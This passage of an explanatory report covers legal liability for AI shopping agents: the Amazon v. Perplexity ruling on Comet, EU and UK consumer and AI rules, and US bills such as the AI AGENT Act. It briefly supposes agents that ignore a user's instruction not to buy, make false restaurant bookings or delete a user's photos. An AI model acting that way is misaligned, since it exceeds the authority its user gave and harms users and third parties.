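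On 4 August the appeals court threw out the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) asked who had accessed Amazon, which let him avoid the question of whose permission counts. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. It worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

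Amazon had also argued that the assistant might choose worse prices, products or delivery options and so damage Amazon's reputation. The court considered the evidence weak, partly because customers who chose to use the assistant might not blame Amazon for the result.

Perplexity's victory is narrow. The court didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including negligence law. It noted that Amazon can still use its terms of service to control how customers enter its store, so a shopper might break those terms without breaking the hacking law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) also doesn't treat the ruling as a final decision on the merits.

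The reasoning also depends on where the software runs. With a remote browser like Operator's, the AI company's own computers contact the website, so a court could decide that the company, as well as the user, had accessed the site.

This argument also has a downside for users. If the user is the one accessing Amazon and the agent is a tool, it is easier to argue that the user also placed whatever order the tool submitted. The court didn't go that far, and a ruling about hacking doesn't determine who pays for a mistaken order, but a bank's lawyer might well cite the ruling.

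Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court refused to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). By 21 September, Amazon had filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation could matter because the appeals court limited its decision to the facts before it and left open what would happen if Perplexity controlled the assistant more directly. The lawsuit continues, with no final ruling on whether a user's permission is enough. Amazon can still try to block agents by technical means, as it has done with Meta's Muse.

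### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for purposes on a fixed list, including hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Shopping and restaurant bookings aren't on the list, so the requirement doesn't cover most consumer agents. It could apply to an agent that assesses whether its user qualifies for a loan.

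The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

Under a separate duty that has applied since 2 August 2026, companies must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. For an errand agent, this mostly protects the people it contacts, such as a restaurant employee who answers its phone call, and doesn't require the agent to get the booking right.

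The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for purely financial losses. Someone whose agent deleted their family photos might have a claim, but a cook whose agent bought a useless knife would not. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

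Older consumer law is more useful to the cook. In both the EU and the UK, people who buy goods online can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, so the cook could return the wrong knife whether the mistake was the agent's or their own. The right has exceptions, including restaurant, travel and leisure bookings for a specific date, so it would not cover a table booked for the wrong Friday.

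In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set out how consumer law applies to AI agents. *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, Downes's article for the consumer group Which?, reports that a retailer is responsible for its agent even if another company designed it. Prices and product details must be accurate, and an agent that compares deals must disclose how it ranks them and any links to suppliers. The CMA suggests that people regularly check the agent's decisions, and expects businesses to act quickly when they find mistakes. Businesses that break the law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

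This guidance, like *Moffatt*, makes a business responsible for the software it uses to deal with customers. Liability is less clear, according to Downes, when an independent assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini sends someone to a fraudulent shop or misdescribes a product. A paying subscriber could argue that the AI company broke its duty under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 to provide services with reasonable care and skill, a duty the company can't exclude in its terms. But the subscriber would have to prove what reasonable care requires of an agent, and AI companies publish few of the error rates that would help.

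British payment protections have a similar gap. For goods that cost between £100 and £30,000, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the credit card company share liability when a shop breaks its contract or misrepresents what it sells. A shop that sends the knife the agent ordered has done neither. Downes adds that it isn't yet clear whether Section 75 or chargeback covers purchases made within an AI platform.

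For now, British payment rules prevent many of these disputes by requiring "active consent" at the point of sale. Downes gives this as the main reason fully autonomous shopping agents aren't readily available in the UK. But a shopper can still mistakenly approve the wrong item, such as a left-handed knife.

### Proposals in the US Congress

No US federal statute deals specifically with an agent's mistaken purchase. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill would create a category of "custodial user agents", which act for a user under documented, limited and revocable permission. It would generally require these agents to record their actions in real time. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority.

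These records would make it easier to show that an agent had ignored an instruction not to buy. But Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence linking the user's request to the records of the shop and the payment service. The user could still have to piece together what happened from several companies' records.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, addresses liability more directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer's December 2026 survey of the bills. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Neither the draft nor the AI AGENT Act is law.

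The draft is mainly about the most advanced AI models, and wrong purchases aren't its main target. Who it covered would depend largely on how any final text defined "third party". A restaurant that lost business because of an agent's false bookings would fit the term more easily than a cook who had asked the agent to buy a knife.
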